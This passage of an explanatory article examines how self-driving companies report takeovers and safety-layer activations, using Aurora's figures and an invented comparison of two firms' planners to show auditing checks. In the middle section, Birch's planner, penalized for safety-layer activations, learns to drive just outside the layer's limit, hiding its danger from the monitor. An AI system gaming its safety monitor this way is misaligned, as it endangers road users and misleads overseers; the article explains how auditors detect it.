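- miles on which the truck received help that Aurora, using simulation among other methods, later judged unnecessary

The last group lets the company remove false alarms, but the company also decides which takeovers were false alarms. The indicator doesn't measure danger either. It penalises on-site help because that is the most expensive kind, so it counts a flat tyre but not a remote hint.

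By the end of 2023 the indicator had reached 99 percent, which left little room to show progress. Aurora then switched to the share of loads that scored 100 percent. This share was 79 percent in the last quarter of 2024, or 88 percent without the first two weeks, when the trucks had a software fault. In the next quarter it was 95 percent for the software chosen for launch and 88 percent across all releases, according to Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025).

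Aurora's loads had averaged about 270 miles, so these shares can be converted into miles between events. If the need for help arises at random, 79 percent corresponds to about one event every 1,100 miles, 88 percent to one every 2,100, and 95 percent to one every 5,300.

Aurora's trucks began driving without anyone aboard in April 2025. The company's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), published that July, no longer included the indicator. It reported more than 20,000 driverless miles, nearly 100 percent punctuality and no collisions attributed to Aurora's system.

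### Two companies with the same counts

All the figures from here on are invented. A company tests version 1 of its planner for 100,000 miles, logging 40 takeovers by safety drivers and 300 activations of the safety layer. Over the same distance, version 2 has 10 takeovers and 60 activations. Suppose the cars average 25 miles per hour, every takeover is critical, and a truck's load would travel 270 miles.

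| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's autonomy percentage | 99.998 | 99.9996 |
| Miles per critical intervention | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Hours between critical interventions | 100 | 400 |
| Share of loads without help | 90% | 97% |

Each measure is the same count of takeovers in another unit, so each has the count's faults. None of them includes the activations.

The best use for override data is still comparing two versions of one planner. Starsky Robotics, the truck developer that published the HackerNoon article about the safety driver who held back, thought miles per disengagement might help it compare versions under similar conditions. Even then, its engineers preferred direct measures, such as how well the truck kept to the centre of its lane.

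Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, both publish the counts above. Their version 1 planners are identical, but only Alder's version 2 is a real improvement. An auditor with full access would find the following.

| Per 100,000 miles, unless stated | Version 1 | Alder's version 2 | Birch's version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published takeovers | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Takeovers under one definition | 40 | 10 | 18 |
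| Takeovers on version 1's mix of roads | 40 | 10 | 34 |
| Activations on version 1's mix of roads | 300 | 60 | 120 |
| Collisions in 1,000 simulated scenes, layer off | 30 | 9 | 52 |
| Activations with the limit tightened by 1 metre | 360 | 72 | 1,100 |
| Discomfort reports | 120 | 80 | 115 |
| Lane blocked for over a minute | 25 | 20 | 70 |

The auditor starts with the complete list of times when anything switched off the self-driving mode, and applies the same definition of what counts to both versions. Between versions, Birch had stopped counting takeovers that happened while the car was standing still. Including them raises its count from 10 to 18.

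The auditor also compares the instructions given to safety drivers, because a driver who steps in early leaves less for the override layer to do. Tesla's data may reflect this. Among its North American customers, automatic emergency braking activated 56 times per million miles on local streets during self-driving. In Europe, where trained operators give the system as little input as possible, Tesla reports 683 activations per million miles. European streets explain only part of the gap, since human drivers there trigger the braking only about twice as often as those in North America. But the European figure is based on 37 activations in 54,000 miles, and on highways the European rate was lower.

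A fair comparison applies each planner's takeover rates to the same mix of roads. Version 1 had 36 takeovers in 60,000 city miles and 4 in 40,000 highway miles. Alder's version 2 drove the same mix, but Birch's drove only 20,000 city miles, with 10 takeovers, and 80,000 highway miles, with 8. Birch's rates are therefore 0.5 takeovers per 1,000 miles in the city and 0.1 on highways. On version 1's mix it would have had 30 + 4 = 34 takeovers, compared with version 1's 40, so most of its apparent improvement disappears.

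Sorting override data by road type leaves other driving conditions unmatched. Tesla has data from nearly two billion miles driven in 2025, but says it can't directly separate that data by traffic density, weather, time of day or scene complexity. Driving both planners repeatedly over fixed routes would match the streets, and alternating them from day to day would help balance the other conditions.

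With 10 takeovers against 40, the takeover rate of Alder's version 2 is between 11 and 51 percent of version 1's, with 95 percent confidence. Version 2's rate would still be lower if the takeovers were as clustered as Pony AI's were. For Birch, the interval runs from 55 percent below version 1's rate to 60 percent above it, so the takeovers no longer show a difference between the versions. The drop in Birch's activations from 300 to 120 is too large to be due to chance, so the auditor has to find another explanation.

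**Replayed events.** The auditor then replays the takeovers in counterfactual simulation. The fair way is to put both versions through both sets of scenes.

| Scenes replayed | Contacts, version 1 | Contacts, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder: 40 from version 1's log | 12 | 2 |
| Alder: 10 from version 2's log | 5 | 3 |
| Birch: 40 from version 1's log | 12 | 5 |
| Birch: 18 from version 2's log | 2 | 6 |

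If Birch replayed only the old log, version 2 would look better, with 5 contacts to version 1's 12. But those 40 scenes are in the log because version 1 got into trouble there, so almost any different planner would do better in them, even one that was just as bad overall but got into trouble in other places. Birch's newer log shows the reverse, with 6 contacts for version 2 and 2 for version 1. Alder's version 2 does better than version 1 even in the scenes where version 2 got into trouble.

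Both versions then drive 1,000 difficult simulated scenes without the safety layer. Neither company used these scenes in training. Alder's version 2 collides in 9 scenes and version 1 in 30. Birch's version 2 collides in 52, a gap too large to be due to chance. Birch had trained it with the layer on and penalized it each time the layer activated.

The auditor tightens the layer's distance limit by a metre and recalculates the activations from the logged proposals. They rise by a fifth for version 1 and for Alder's version 2. For Birch's version 2 they rise ninefold, from 120 to 1,100. The activations were missing from its original count because it had been driving just outside the old limit.

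A planner can have few overrides and still drive jerkily, or block traffic by stopping and waiting. *Developing IncidentUIdroid* (Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang, 2020) describes how Nvidia's test crews caught some of this. The second crew member pressed a button after any unpredictable manoeuvre, whether or not anyone took over, and rated the discomfort of front-to-back and sideways motion separately in a survey. Birch's version 2 is about as comfortable as version 1 but blocks a lane almost three times as often, which is consistent with the takeovers that the company had stopped counting.

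Alder's version 2 is better on every check. Judged by takeovers, it is somewhere between two and nine times better, but 100,000 miles can't show how it handles problems that occur once in a million miles. Birch's version 2 has no measurable advantage in takeovers, blocks more traffic, and is more dangerous whenever the layer fails to act. The published counts don't show this difference between the two companies.

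### What the checks cost

The largest part of the work is the driving. At 25 miles per hour, driving each version 100,000 miles takes 4,000 hours, about a year's work for two full-time safety drivers. That distance was enough here because Alder's improvement was so large. Detecting a 20 percent improvement on a rate of one takeover every 2,500 miles would take about 880,000 miles per version.

| Check | Further cost | Can outsiders do it? |
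|---|---|---|
| Same definitions | About 150 hours to read 900 log entries (at Waymo's Phoenix rate and ten minutes each) | No, they see only the events a company reports |
| Same roads | Little if the company logged miles by road type; otherwise more driving (for Birch, 1,600 hours to match the city miles) | Only if the company publishes miles and takeovers by road type |
| Interval | A few minutes of arithmetic | Yes, from counts and miles |
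| Replayed events | A simulator with realistic road users, the sensor recordings and working copies of both versions | No |
| Layer off | The same, plus 2,000 simulated drives | No |
| Margins | Storage of every proposed command and distance | Partly, for hard braking, from California's new reports |
| Comfort and blocked traffic | A second person in the car | Partly, since passengers, city officials and fire crews see some of it |

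Several of these checks require the company to prepare in advance. If it kept only the executed commands, it can't recalculate the activations, and if it can no longer run version 1, it can't replay the new scenes with that version.

An auditor would need Birch's software and logs to show that version 2 is worse, but far less to show that the published improvement is mostly an illusion, because the claim fails the interval check, which doesn't require a simulator. A journalist could show this with a spreadsheet if Birch had to publish its miles by road type and every takeover with its reason.
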